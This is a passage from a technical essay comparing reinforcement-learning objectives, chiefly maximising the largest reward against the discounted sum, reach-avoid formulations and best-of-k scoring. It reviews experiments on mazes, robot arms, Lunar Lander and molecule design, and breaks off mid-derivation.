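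If the agent can move left, the delay under the sum is shorter, because the value of going back to s₂ raises the estimates at the goal. Veviurko and colleagues allowed this move in their version of the chain, and they also found that the maximum had a clear advantage when they skipped many of the goal updates.

The sum can also have a fixed target if the goal ends the episode, but then even a tiny halfway reward is enough to keep the agent in s₂. With the sum, the designer has to choose between a goal that is quick to learn and one that can compete with the halfway reward, while with the maximum the same goal can do both.

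Taking the maximum speeds up learning less away from the goal. Where the immediate reward is zero, the target is γ times the next estimate (or y, if that is larger), so value still moves back one step per update. If the agent has received no reward so far, the action gap along a corridor is also as small as it is with a sparse reward that ends the episode.

### No reason to stay, but none to leave

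The second claimed advantage is that an agent that has settled at a halfway point can explore from there without reducing its return. Suppose it has received 0.5 there and has never seen the goal. Under the sum, staying is worth 50, so every step spent elsewhere loses about 0.5. Under the maximum, receiving another 0.5 adds nothing, and the agent keeps the 0.5 it already has whatever it does next.

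(The conclusion of the paper describes max-reward agents as "more prone to getting stuck in local optima". This is presumably a slip, since the explanation that follows it argues for the opposite.)

However, the agent also has no reason to leave. Until it has evidence of a larger reward, every action has the same value, y. A greedy agent's choice then depends on how it breaks ties or on small errors in its estimates. Equal values also make the policy gradient zero on average and leave TD3's actor with no gradient to follow.

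Something other than the reward has to move the agent away from the halfway point. Veviurko and colleagues give the example of PPO's entropy bonus, which favours more random policies. A small bonus can't outweigh 0.5 per step when rewards are summed, but under the maximum, staying at the halfway point adds nothing to the return, so the bonus makes the policy there more random until the agent wanders off. TD3 relies instead on the noise it adds to its actions.

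How well this works depends on how hard the goal is to reach from the halfway point. If the goal is a few steps away, the agent will soon find it by wandering. If reaching it takes a long run of correct choices, random actions will almost never succeed, just as in DeepSea. An agent that maximises its largest reward loses nothing by searching, but it still needs a good way to search.

### How discounting limits the benefit

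Veviurko and colleagues argue that the max-reward return makes rewards easier to design, because the designer only has to give better states larger rewards. They say the best policy doesn't change as long as reaching the goal gives the largest reward. With discounting, this is true only if the goal is close enough.

Suppose the agent has received a reward of 0.5 and γ is 0.99. A goal worth 1 that it reaches k steps later counts as 0.99ᵏ, which first falls below 0.5 at k = 69. Reaching a goal 69 or more steps away therefore adds nothing to the return, even if the agent knows the route. In general, a goal worth 1 adds nothing once γᵏ is less than the reward the agent already has. The table gives the largest number of steps at which the goal still adds something.

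| Best reward so far | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.995 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 229 | 459 | 2,301 |
| 0.5 | 68 | 138 | 692 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 21 | 105 |

A larger halfway reward therefore shortens the distance over which the goal still affects the agent's choices. When there are several rewards along a route, they also have to grow fast enough for the agent to gain by moving from one to the next. If they are 20 steps apart and γ is 0.99, each has to be at least 22% larger than the one before.

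An agent that maximises the sum and can stay at the goal stops heading for it at the same distance as one that maximises its largest reward. Beyond that distance, the sum-maximising agent strictly prefers to wait. So does an agent using the 2020 rule, which has no memory of earlier rewards and values staying at 0.5. An agent that carries y is indifferent, so it might still reach the goal by chance, but this wouldn't teach it to go back, because the success leaves its return unchanged. Raising γ extends the distance from which an agent will head for the goal, but usually slows convergence.

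The designer could also avoid the limit by rewarding the agent only for improvements. If h is the best reward so far, without any rescaling, the agent receives max(0, r − h) on each step. These improvements add up to the largest reward, so an ordinary algorithm that maximises their sum also maximises the largest reward, provided h is part of the state and there is no discounting. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces a general way to turn objectives like the maximum into ordinary sums, so that standard methods apply directly.

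Discounting these rewards gives a slightly different objective from the max-reward return. An agent that has received 0.5 and reaches the goal k steps later gets a further 0.5 × 0.99ᵏ. For a goal 200 steps away, that is only about 0.07, but the amount is positive at any distance, so the agent always has some reason to go on. However, the agent also gains from collecting the halfway reward early, and may take a longer route to the goal to do so.

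## How strong is the evidence that maximising the largest reward prevents stalling?

Most of the evidence comes from one paper and a few simulated tasks. The simplest task is the small grid where ordinary Q-learning always took the bottom row and never went for the largest reward, the 9 in the top row. *Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning* reports that on the same grid, Q-learning with the max-reward rule learned in all ten runs to go up the left-hand edge, which avoids the penalties of 8, and then along the top row to the 9. If the 9 is the goal, changing the objective removed the stall. The grid has only 36 cells and fixed outcomes, so both agents could easily find the 9, and they differed only in what they tried to maximise.

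Veviurko and colleagues test a harder case, in which going to the goal has the highest cumulative return but the agent still fails to learn to go there.

### A chain with few examples of the goal

In their first experiment, Veviurko and colleagues used the five-state chain with a halfway reward. In each pass, the program updated the estimate for every action in every state, but it skipped updates for entering or staying in the goal with a probability of 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. They counted the passes the agent needed before its table of estimates gave the optimal policy.

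At the higher skip rates, agents that maximised their largest reward needed significantly fewer passes than agents that maximised the sum. In a summary from October 2024, Veviurko and colleagues add that the advantage was greatest when the halfway reward was small. (The summary also lists "more prone to getting stuck in local optima" among the method's appealing properties, which all but confirms that the same phrase in the paper's conclusion is a slip for "less prone".)

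Skipping updates does little harm when the agent maximises the largest reward, because it needs only one update for entering the goal and one for staying there. On average, it has received both after 1 pass with no skipping, and after 1.8, 3.4 and 14.7 passes at the three higher skip rates.

The chain is good evidence about one cause of stalling, the failure to use data that contain the goal. The program supplies every transition, so exploration doesn't affect the result. But the agents used tables instead of neural networks. They also used the 2020 rule instead of the new one, which keeps track of the best reward so far, y. The two rules lead to the same policy here because the chain is deterministic.

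### Mazes with rewards along the route

For the main experiment, the researchers used Farama's rolling ball in two mazes. In one, the target was always in the same place. In the other, it appeared at one of two places, chosen at random for each episode. They compared TD3 and PPO with their max-reward versions under six rewards.

The sparse reward was 1 at the target and 0 elsewhere. A second reward was e^(−straight-line distance). The other four used path distance. If a cell is D cells from the target along the shortest path, its reward was

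β^(D+1) if D is a multiple of k, and 0 otherwise,

with k set to 1, 2, 3 or 4, and a reward of 1 for reaching the target. With β = 0.9 and k = 4, for example, the ball earns 0.59 per step when it is four cells away, 0.39 when it is eight cells away, and nothing in between.

The paper presents the results as learning curves and has no table of final success rates, so the comparison is mostly qualitative. With the path-distance rewards, the max-reward algorithms worked at all four spacings, while the standard algorithms tended to settle on suboptimal policies as the rewarded cells were spaced further apart.

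With the sparse reward, results were inconsistent, and Veviurko and colleagues put this down to insufficient exploration, which the maximum doesn't fix.

Results with the straight-line distance depended heavily on the maze layout, and the paper doesn't single out maximising the largest reward as a cure for stalling. This is probably because using the maximum removes the incentive for the ball to stay behind a wall without adding an incentive to leave.

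The clearest successes therefore came from rewards that require a map. A designer who has a map could also reward every cell, as Veviurko and colleagues did when they tuned the standard algorithms, or use potential-based shaping with the same distances. Their results show that maximising the largest reward makes agents less sensitive to the spacing of the rewards, but they didn't compare it with shaping or novelty bonuses, so it remains open whether this is the best way to use a map.

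### Differences in settings

The standard and max-reward algorithms also ran with different settings. The last row of the table is a calculation from the values above it.

| | PPO | Max-reward PPO | TD3 | Max-reward TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor γ | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| λ | 0.95 | 1 | Not used | Not used |
| Rollout length | 1,024 | 2,048 | Not used | Not used |
| β in the path-distance reward | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
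| Slowest useful speed, in steps per cell | 5 | 51 | 10 | 21 |

PPO collects a stretch of experience, called a rollout, and then updates the policy. The parameter λ controls how much PPO relies on the rewards that followed an action rather than on the critic's estimates. If an unexpected reward arrives n steps after an action, it adds (γλ)ⁿ times its size to PPO's estimate of how good the action was. With the standard settings, this factor is 54% for a reward 10 steps later and 9% for a reward 40 steps later. With the max-reward settings, it is 99% at 10 steps and 96% at 40.

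Standard PPO would therefore have had more trouble learning from widely spaced rewards even if both versions had maximised the same return. Veviurko and colleagues attribute the same pattern to maximising the largest reward instead of cumulative return, but their PPO experiment can't separate the two explanations.

The last row of the table shows another effect of γ. Moving one cell closer to the target raises the available reward by a factor of 1/β, but a delay of n steps multiplies its value by γⁿ, so moving on is worthwhile only if γⁿ is greater than β. This limits the ball to about five steps per cell, or half a second, under standard PPO, and to 51 steps under max-reward PPO. A skilled agent may be fast enough for both. But an agent that takes ten steps per cell would lower its return by moving on under standard PPO, and raise it under max-reward PPO. The limit is the same for every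 spacing, so it can't explain on its own why the standard agents did worse when the rewards were further apart.

The TD3 comparison is easier to interpret, because TD3 doesn't use λ and the two discount factors are closer. Using different settings may still be fair, since each algorithm may work best with its own. But the paper reports no runs of the standard algorithms with the max-reward settings, so how much of the improvement came from maximising the largest reward is hard to tell.

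Some choices helped the standard algorithms. Veviurko and colleagues chose β by running standard TD3 and PPO with seven values, using ten random seeds each, and the max-reward algorithms then used the values that suited the standard ones. The researchers also tried subtracting 1 from every reward. This worked best, so the standard algorithms used it in all the path-distance experiments. The subtraction doesn't change the best policy here, because episodes continue after the ball reaches the target, but it makes initial estimates of zero optimistic, which encourages exploration. The max-reward algorithms couldn't use it because they need rewards of at least zero.

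The measure of success, on the other hand, favours max-reward agents, because an episode counted as a success even if the ball only rolled through the target. A max-reward agent that wanders away from a halfway cell may roll through the target by chance, so a high success rate doesn't mean the agent has learned a direct route.

### A maze with random slips

The best-controlled comparison in the paper is between two max-reward agents. Veviurko and colleagues used the path-distance reward with k = 3 and changed the single-target maze so that, with some fixed probability, a random action replaced the agent's choice. Max-reward TD3 solved the task, while a version of TD3 with the 2020 rule was highly inconsistent. Because both agents maximised the largest reward, this result supports the idea that an agent should remember the best reward so far when outcomes are random.

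The experiment is weaker evidence on whether the maximum is better than the sum, because the researchers chose k = 3 as a spacing where the maximum already had an advantage without slips. The slips were also fairly harmless, since a ball that goes the wrong way can roll back. A maze with pits would be a harder test and would show whether an agent that carries y takes more risks and falls in more often.

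### Pushing and sliding with a robot arm

Veviurko and colleagues also tested TD3 on two of Farama's robot-arm tasks, *Push* and *Slide*. In *Slide*, the target is out of the arm's reach, so the arm has to hit a puck hard enough that it slides there. Episodes lasted 100 steps, and the reward was minus the distance between the object and the target. The max-reward version presumably added a constant to keep the reward positive.

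Standard TD3 failed completely on both tasks, while max-reward TD3 learned to reach the target on both. This is probably the paper's most impressive result. The reward is the standard one for these tasks and doesn't require a map. The only difference in the listed settings is the discount factor, which is 0.99 for standard TD3 and 0.995 for max-reward TD3.

The researchers believe that the maximum helped because it involves less bootstrapping, which matters when the agent rarely sees the goal. But maximising the sum may also have discouraged the agent from practising. Suppose a puck starts 0.3 metres from the target. If the arm never touches it, the cumulative return over 100 steps is about −19. If the arm hits it too hard, so that it crosses the target after 20 steps and stops half a metre beyond, the return is about −28. An agent that can't yet control the puck therefore gets a higher return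 by leaving it alone.

When the agent maximises the largest reward, with 1 added to every reward, leaving the puck alone is worth 0.7 and the clumsy shot about 0.9. The agent therefore has a reason to keep hitting the puck, which may give it enough experience to learn the task. An episode again counted as a success if the object reached the target at any point, so the experiment doesn't show how often the object stayed there.

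Veviurko and colleagues also don't compare their method with hindsight relabelling. They note that standard methods were already known to fail on these tasks without special techniques, and relabelling is the obvious one to compare with because its inventors had tested it on pushing and sliding in 2017. The results show that maximising the largest reward can make TD3 succeed where it otherwise fails, but not that this works better than relabelling or that the two would work well together.

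### When the largest reward is not the goal

*Recursive Reward Aggregation* reports a goal-reaching task, Lunar Lander, in which maximising the largest reward made the agent perform worse. The agent controls a spacecraft's main engine and two side thrusters and has to land gently on a pad. It earns rewards for getting closer to the pad, staying upright and landing softly, and is penalised for using fuel, hitting the ground hard and drifting away. The episode ends when the craft lands, crashes or leaves the area.

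The researchers trained TD3 with five ways of combining these rewards. With the discounted sum, the agent learned a smooth descent. With the discounted maximum, it used its engines aggressively and flew erratically, which led to hard landings and failed missions. Adding the sum and the maximum gave results similar to the sum alone, but with slightly riskier flying. The evidence consists of charts averaged over four random seeds and sample trajectories, so it shows how the agents behaved more clearly than how often they crashed.

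The lander has to arrive slowly and upright, whereas the ball in a maze only has to touch the target, and nothing the ball does on the way can ruin the attempt. The lander learns to land this way largely from the penalties, which an agent that maximises its largest reward ignores. When such an agent crashes, it loses only the chance of a larger reward later.

Discounting may have made this worse. In the standard version of the game, a safe landing earns 100 points. With γ at 0.99, that is worth about 13 points if the landing is 200 steps away and 5 if it is 300 steps away. The largest discounted reward may then come from rushing towards the pad, which can earn a few points, rather than from landing.

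The algorithm also differed from the one Veviurko and colleagues recommend. It combined each reward with the next estimate, as the 2020 rule does, and gave the agent no record of its best reward so far. Adding that record might improve the agent's decisions when outcomes are random, but it wouldn't give the agent a reason to avoid crashing.

The same paper gives two more examples, using simulated walking robots that have no goal to reach. A one-legged robot trained on the maximum moved so aggressively that it lost its balance, and a four-legged one ran too fast and rolled over. In a small grid world, however, the maximum worked as intended. The only positive reward was at the goal, and the agent took a short route to it, ignoring the small penalty for each step.

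### Molecules and faster programs

Using the maximum is more obviously useful when the agent is searching for one excellent result. For their main experiment, Gottipati and colleagues used PGFS, an existing drug-design system in which an agent builds a molecule through a series of chemical reactions. After each reaction, the agent receives a score for the new molecule. They replaced the sum in the system's learning rule with the maximum and trained both versions for 400,000 steps. The table shows the best score each method found during training; higher is better.

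| Score | Random search | PGFS with the sum | PGFS with the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to known drugs | 0.948 | 0.948 | 0.948 |
| Tendency to dissolve in fat | 8.86 | 27.22 | 27.60 |
| Predicted activity, first HIV target | 7.65 | 7.89 | 7.97 |
| Predicted activity, second HIV target | 7.25 | 7.55 | 7.67 |
| Predicted activity, third HIV target | 8.79 | 9.05 | 9.20 |

Maximising the largest reward did slightly better than maximising the sum on four of the five scores. Gottipati and colleagues describe it as better on all five, but even random search matched it on the first. The advantage was clearer for the 100 best molecules on the second HIV target, which averaged 7.51 with the maximum and 7.16 with the sum. They also found that the max-reward version was sensitive to γ and that the best value differed for each score, so using the method on a new score would probably require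 tuning γ again.

These results provide little evidence about stalling. Every molecule gets a score, so the agent never has to search without feedback, and the version that maximised the sum didn't get stuck. The experiment mainly shows that an agent finds slightly better single results if the designer trains it to look for them.

Neither the maze nor the robot-arm experiments appear to have been independently replicated as of December 2026. The closest follow-up is *MaxCode* (Ou, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026), which applies the max-reward return to making computer programs run faster. A language model repeatedly rewrites a program, and the reward depends on how much faster the new version runs. Before each new attempt, the model is given information that includes the best reward so far, which is y in the maze experiments. The researchers used the return to guide a search, but they kept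 the model's parameters fixed instead of training it to maximise the return.

With the method added to CUDA-LLM, an existing search technique, the median of each program's best speedup rose from 2.49 to 3.17 times the original speed on the first level of a benchmark for graphics processors, and from 1.45 to 1.61 on the second. On a set of C++ programs, it rose from 1.42 to 1.74.

It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from the maximum. The original technique already continued from the fastest correct program in each round. Ou and colleagues also added a second language model that critiqued each attempt, so the main results combine the effects of the critiques and of remembering the best reward. When they added only the critiques to a simpler method with two rounds of rewriting, the median speedup stayed at 1.00 on both levels of the graphics benchmark and rose to just 1.03 on the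 C++ programs. However, two rounds may have been too few for the critiques to make much difference.

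## What other ways of combining rewards over time can express reaching a goal?

Many rules besides the sum and the maximum can turn a sequence of rewards into one number, and some express reaching a goal more directly. If the only reward is 1 at the goal, the undiscounted maximum is 1 when the agent arrives and 0 when it doesn't, so its average over many episodes is the success rate. The minimum can express safety in the same way. If the reward is −1 for falling into a pit and 0 otherwise, the minimum's average over episodes is the negative of the probability of a fall.

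### Building a score one reward at a time

*Recursive Reward Aggregation* puts such rules in a common form. Each rule has a starting value, an update that combines one reward with the result for all later rewards, and a final step that produces the score. The calculation runs backwards from the end of the episode. The table applies four rules, without discounting, to the rewards 0, 0.5, 0, 1, which an agent might collect by passing through a halfway point on its way to the goal.

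| Rule | Starting value | Update for reward r | Final step | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | s = 0 | s becomes r + s | None | 1.5 |
| Maximum | m = −∞ | m becomes max(r, m) | None | 1 |
| Minimum | m = ∞ | m becomes min(r, m) | None | 0 |
| Mean | n = 0, s = 0 | n becomes n + 1, s becomes s + r | s/n | 0.375 |

To discount any of the first three, the designer multiplies the result for the later rewards by γ before each update. Computing the mean requires tracking both the average of the later rewards and their count, because the average can't be updated without the count.

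The rule for combining rewards changes how the agent behaves. In the paper's small grid world, where step penalties varied from cell to cell, the agent ignored the penalties when it used the maximum. With the minimum it was risk-averse, because only the worst penalty on a route counts, and with the mean it sought the best average reward per step.

Neither the minimum nor the mean is a safe choice for goal-reaching. The goal's reward is never the smallest on the route, so under the minimum the agent has no reason to arrive except to avoid further penalties. Under the mean, waiting forever at a halfway point worth x per step scores x, while reaching a goal n steps away and ending the episode scores 1/n, so the agent waits whenever x is greater than 1/n. Penalising variation can be even worse. On Lunar Lander, agents that maximised the sum minus the variance stayed in the air until the mission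 ended, because any landing or crash brings one very large reward or penalty.

### When the learning rule has one solution

For a fixed policy, the general Bellman equation has a unique solution if, whatever the reward, the update shrinks the difference between any two results for the later rewards to at most k times its original size, for some fixed k below 1. The discounted sum, maximum and minimum all satisfy this condition with k = γ. Without discounting, none of the four rules does.

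Finding the best policy also requires that a better result later on never makes the whole episode worse. The mean doesn't meet this requirement. Suppose the first step gives no reward, and the agent then chooses between one step worth 1 and three steps worth 0.9 each. The single step has the higher mean from the second state onwards (1 against 0.9), but the lower mean over the whole episode (0.5 against 0.675). No policy is best from both states, so the paper's theorem about optimal values, which concerns a policy that is best from every state, doesn't apply here.

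When outcomes are random, the average of a sum still equals the sum of the averages, but this isn't generally true of the maximum or the minimum, which is why the 2020 max-reward rule misjudged gambles. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* treats averaging the combined rewards and combining the average rewards as different objectives, each useful for some purposes. To maximise the average of the combined rewards, it suggests learning the whole distribution of possible results in each state. For most rules, it isn't known when such learning converges, and convergence is subtle even for the discounted sum.

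### What planning and one-number rules can handle

If the agent has a model of its environment and nothing is random, it can plan for a wide range of objectives. In *Planning with General Objective Functions*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2020) consider objectives that don't depend on the order of the rewards, such as the median or the sum of the k largest.

Suppose the agent wants its third-largest reward to be as high as possible. The algorithm picks a threshold, say 0.8, and finds the route with the most rewards of at least 0.8. If that route has three or more such rewards, the threshold is achievable. The algorithm repeats this for other thresholds and keeps the highest achievable one. Counting rewards is a sum, so an ordinary Bellman equation can find the best route for each threshold. For the single largest reward, the algorithm only needs to check whether the agent can reach a state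 with a reward of at least the threshold.

The general method requires that the order of the rewards not affect the score, and that the score change little when rewards change by a small percentage or when tiny rewards are replaced with zero. Wang and colleagues prove that if any one of these three conditions is dropped, planning can take exponentially long in the worst case. The first condition rules out discounting, which makes a reward's value depend on when it arrives. The running time is polynomial in the episode's length H, but the exponent can be large. For one broad family of objectives and an error of 0.1, it is about 23, before allowing for a constant factor that multiplies it.

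Cui and Yu start from Q-learning instead and replace the addition in its update with another operation. Their method doesn't need a map, but it only works for scores that can be computed by updating a single number, which excludes the mean. Their main example is the minimum, which suits communication networks because a route is only as fast as its slowest link. In a wireless network, their method learned noticeably faster and more steadily than an earlier one that estimated values from complete attempts. But their guarantee of finding the best policy does not cover random outcomes.

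### Paying only for changes in the score

*Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* changes the reward but not the learning algorithm. After each step, the agent's new reward is the score for all the original rewards so far minus the score one step earlier. The new rewards add up to the final score because the intermediate scores cancel, as in potential-based shaping. The state must also include the information needed to calculate the next new reward.

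| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Payment for the maximum | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Payment for the mean | 0 | 0.25 | −0.08 | 0.21 | 0.375 |

To get the maximum from an ordinary sum, a designer can reward only improvements on the best reward so far. Rewards of 0, x, 0, 1 become 0, x, 0, 1 − x, and staying at the halfway point adds nothing after the first x. The stalls that the maximum prevents come from rewarding the same achievement repeatedly, and this change stops that without a new Bellman equation.

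The paper proves that the converted rewards a policy collects add up, on average, to its average score, even when outcomes are random. Standard algorithms keep their usual guarantees because the converted task is an ordinary reinforcement learning task. The state can always store the full list of past rewards, but most useful scores need far less, such as one extra number for the maximum or two for the mean.

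A two-step example shows why the memory matters. The score is the smaller of two rewards, and the first is 1 or −1 with equal probability. For the second, the agent can take a guaranteed 0 or a gamble that gives 1 with 90% probability and −2 with 10% probability. After a 1 it should gamble, because that gives an average score of 0.7 instead of 0. After a −1 it should take the 0, because a 1 can't raise the minimum and a −2 would lower it. This policy scores −0.15 on average.

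The paper reports −0.5 for Cui and Yu's method, which has no memory and always takes the reward of 0. Most of that gap comes from the value assigned to the end of the episode. The reported estimates imply that this value was 0, which makes a reward of 1 look no better than a reward of 0. If the value were ∞, the natural starting value for a minimum, the same method would always gamble and score −0.2, so the missing memory accounts for only 0.05 of the difference.

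The experiments closest to goal-reaching are searches in which only the best state along the way matters. In one, an agent simplified diagrams of quantum processes. Ordinary PPO needed about twice as many training steps to reach its best performance as a version rewarded only for reaching a new best state. The researchers attribute this to exploration, because the second agent is not penalised for temporarily making a diagram more complicated. In a search for quantum error-correcting codes, the two versions did about equally well. When the task was to prepare the quantum states used in such codes, average performance over training was 3% to 62% higher for the version rewarded only for new best states.

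The payments can also make learning harder. When attempts lasted many hundreds of steps, the agent learned slowly at first. The researchers suggest that an untrained agent mostly makes things worse and so receives zero on almost every step. If so, the conversion removes the incentive to wait but brings back the difficulty of learning from a sparse reward.

### Reaching a target without entering a forbidden set

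An agent that maximises its largest reward ignores penalties, while one that maximises a sum will accept a fall if the reward is high enough. Reach-avoid objectives prevent both by combining a maximum with a minimum. Let g(s) be positive inside the target and negative outside it, and let c(s) be negative inside a forbidden set, such as a pit, and positive elsewhere. The best value then satisfies

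v(s) = min{c(s), max[g(s), max v(s′)]},

where the innermost maximum is over the states the agent can move to. If g and c are always 1 or −1, the scores are as follows.

| Behaviour | Score |
|---|---|
| Wait at the start | −1 |
| Fall into the pit, climb out and reach the target | −1 |
| Go round the pit to the target | 1 |
| Reach the target, then fall into the pit | 1 |

No reward can make up for entering the pit before reaching the target. The last row shows that the objective does not constrain what happens after the agent reaches the target, so a designer who cares about that must add another condition. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that the two requirements belong together because a robot can easily stay safe by never moving, and can reach its target more easily if it ignores safety. The paper adapts deep Q-learning to the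 combined objective and demonstrates the method on a spacecraft that has to reach a target region without touching the ground or the edges of the screen.

Without discounting, however, the equation can have many solutions. If two safe states lead only to each other and neither is in the target, the equation becomes v = min{1, max[−1, v]}, and any value from −1 to 1 satisfies it. The true value is −1, but an agent whose estimates started at 1 would never correct them.

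The same thing happens when safety is the only objective. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, describe the solution that Fisac and colleagues proposed in 2019:

v(s) = (1 − γ)c(s) + γ min{c(s), max v(s′)}.

One can read this as an episode that ends after each step with probability 1 − γ. The equation has a unique solution, but discounting can make an agent look safe when it cannot avoid failure. Suppose an agent is certain to fall into a pit n steps from now, whatever it does. Its safety margin c is 1 on every step before the fall and −1 from then on. The value is then 1 − 2γⁿ, which for γ = 0.99 is positive when the fall is 69 or more steps away.

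### Preserving the answer under discounting

*Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (El-Hajj, Solanki et al., 2026) discounts in a way that avoids this error. In reward form, an agent that reaches state s after t steps gets a score of γᵗg(s), and its value is the highest score it can achieve. Since γᵗ is positive, discounting changes the size of a score but never its sign.

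They prove that the corresponding Bellman equation has a unique solution and that repeated updates converge to it. They also show that this solution equals the value function from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory for finding the states from which a system can reach a target. That method becomes impractical for systems with many dimensions, so learning the same function from samples would be useful. In numerical tests, the boundaries between reachable and unreachable states closely matched the Hamilton–Jacobi solution. The theory assumes that outcomes are not random.

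Written for separate time steps, the rule is

v(s) = max[g(s), γ max v(s′)],

which has the same form as the 2020 max-reward rule. An unlimited time horizon makes the sign harder to use. If the agent can never reach the target, every score is negative but shrinks towards zero with time, so the best achievable value is exactly zero. If the target is 500 steps away, the value is positive, but with γ at 0.99 it is only 0.0066 times the margin inside the target. A neural network could easily confuse the two. With a fixed time limit, unreachable states keep a negative value.

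### Random outcomes and costs

Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that must reach the target safely with at least a given probability p, at the lowest possible cost. For a fixed policy, they use a discounted version of the reach-avoid equation that averages over outcomes. With signs changed to match the formulas above, it is

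v(s) = min{c(s), max[g(s), γE v(s′)]}.

They prove that the solution is unique. If c is 1 in safe states and −1 in forbidden ones, and g is 1 in the target and negative elsewhere, any positive v(s) is a lower bound on the probability of reaching the target safely from s. The bound can be loose. If the next step leads to the target with probability 0.9 and into a pit otherwise, v is 0.99 × (0.9 − 0.1), or about 0.79, because the equation counts the pit as −1. Discounting also lowers the bound, to only 0.13 for a route that always succeeds but takes 200 steps.

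Pan and colleagues correct for discounting by dividing v by the average of γᵀ over successful attempts, where T is the number of steps taken. The result is a better estimate of the probability, but it is no longer a guaranteed lower bound. The agent also needs some successes of its own to learn this average.

A simpler equation sets v to 1 in the target, 0 in forbidden states and γE v(s′) elsewhere. Its solution is the success rate multiplied by the average of γᵀ over successes, so here dividing by that average would recover the exact probability. For example, a route that succeeds 70% of the time and takes 50 steps has v = 0.7 × 0.605, and dividing by 0.605 gives 0.7. But this equation is harder to learn from because the only positive signal comes from the target. The table shows how often agents reached the target after the same amount of training, with the correction for discounting in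 both cases.

| Task | Simpler equation | Equation with g and c |
|---|---|---|
| Running robot (Safety HalfCheetah) | 44% | 80% |
| Hopping robot (Safety Hopper) | 32% | 94% |
| Navigation (PointGoal) | 45% | 78% |
| Aircraft (FixedWing) | 47% | 88% |

The equation with the looser bound led to much better policies, which suggests that a dense learning signal mattered more here than an accurate value. The advantage also depends on the designer choosing a g that varies usefully outside the target. The researchers prove convergence only to a locally optimal policy for an approximate version of their objective, so the agent could still stall.

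When p was 0, the objective caused the hopping robot to stall. The agent kept its costs down by barely moving and seldom reached the target. Values of p from 0.1 to 0.7 gave high success rates at moderate cost. Above 0.7, costs rose sharply while success rates improved little, probably because random noise in the robot's actions meant that near-certain success required very high costs.

Rao and colleagues combine safety with an ordinary sum of task rewards. Their agent learns a safety value for its current policy and caps the value of future task rewards at that level, so an unsafe action gets a low value however much task reward it brings. The safety value changes whenever the policy does, so they update it faster than the task value.

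They prove that learning with a table of estimates converges to the highest return that any safe policy can achieve. The estimates must first come close to a set where the resulting policies are all safe, and the designer must multiply the safety margin by a large enough factor to keep the cap from interfering with safe behaviour. With rewards of up to 1, γ at 0.99 and a smallest safety margin of 0.1, this factor must be about 1,000. They warn that such large factors can make training numerically unstable.

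A neural-network version of the method kept average safety costs at or below 0.03 on all 11 simulated tasks, even while a second policy tried to disturb the robot. It had the highest reward on six tasks, and on four of the others, the methods that scored higher also had more safety violations. These results show that the method can enforce safety, but most of the tasks reward a robot for moving forward, so they don't test whether it helps an agent find a distant goal. Because the method still sums discounted task rewards, a reward at a halfway point could presumably still keep the agent there.

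### The probability of ever reaching the goal

If the designer cares only about success, the most direct objective is the undiscounted probability of ever reaching the goal. Its value is 1 at the goal, 0 in a permanent trap, and elsewhere

v(s) = max E[v(s′)],

where the maximum is over actions. An agent choosing between the short route with a pit and the long way round compares 0.7 with 1, and takes the long route however many steps it adds. But this value is harder to learn than a discounted one.

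As with an undiscounted sum, early overestimates may never go away. For example, in a closed room with no way to the goal, a value of 1 in every state satisfies the equation. The correct solution is the smallest one, which an agent that knew the transition probabilities could find by starting every estimate outside the goal at zero and applying the equation repeatedly. But a learning agent has to update its estimates while its knowledge is still wrong.

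The fading damping factor that Baldan and colleagues propose deals with this. If f(v) is the result of applying the Bellman equation to the current estimates v, the new estimates are

(1 − β)[αv + (1 − α)f(v)],

where α controls how much of the old estimate the agent keeps. The damping β shrinks towards zero, but slowly enough that its values add up to infinity, as 1/n does for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. This lets false values decay completely without permanently lowering the true ones. Under suitable conditions, the estimates converge to the smallest solution even though the agent is still learning the transition probabilities. The proof covers agents that build a model of the task, not the neural networks in most of the experiments above.

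Tiny errors in such a model can also have large effects. Suppose the model gives each step in the closed room a one-in-a-million chance of leading to the goal. If the agent can stay in the room forever, it will calculate a success rate of 1, when the true rate is 0. With γ at 0.99, the same error would produce a value of only about 0.0001. An agent that estimates probabilities by counting transitions never makes this mistake, because it never observes an impossible move, but one that uses a neural network might make it.

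Even correct values may not be enough to choose an action. In an ordinary maze, the ball can always roll back, so the goal stays reachable, every position has a value of 1, and every move looks equally good. A greedy agent with the correct value function could therefore move back and forth forever. A penalty of −1 per step would break the tie but, as in Koenig and Liu's analysis, can't be used to compare plans that all carry some risk of a permanent trap.

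A discount factor γ close to 1 is still a practical compromise, and the discounted value never overstates the success rate. Pan and colleagues cite a result that if the true success rate is above p, the discounted value is also above p for some γ below 1. For a 200-step route that always works, the discounted value reaches 90% only if γ is at least 0.9995.

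## Does rewarding the best of several attempts help when success is rare?

An agent that maximises its largest reward compares the rewards within a single attempt. A designer can instead let the agent make k separate attempts at the same task and score the set by its best attempt. In the ten-step corridor with an early exit, maximising the largest reward makes no difference because each attempt contains at most one reward, but scoring the best of k attempts can make the agent learn to reach the goal.

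### The corridor with several attempts

If the agent goes right with the same probability θ in every state, its reward for an attempt is 0.1 with probability 1 − θ (the early exit), 1 with probability θ¹⁰ (the goal), and 0 otherwise.

The best of k attempts is below 1 only if all of them miss the goal, which has probability (1 − θ¹⁰)ᵏ. It is zero only if all of them start down the corridor and turn left later, which has probability (θ − θ¹⁰)ᵏ. The first outcome costs 0.9 and the second a further 0.1, so the expected best reward and its slope are

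Jₖ(θ) = 1 − 0.9(1 − θ¹⁰)ᵏ − 0.1(θ − θ¹⁰)ᵏ

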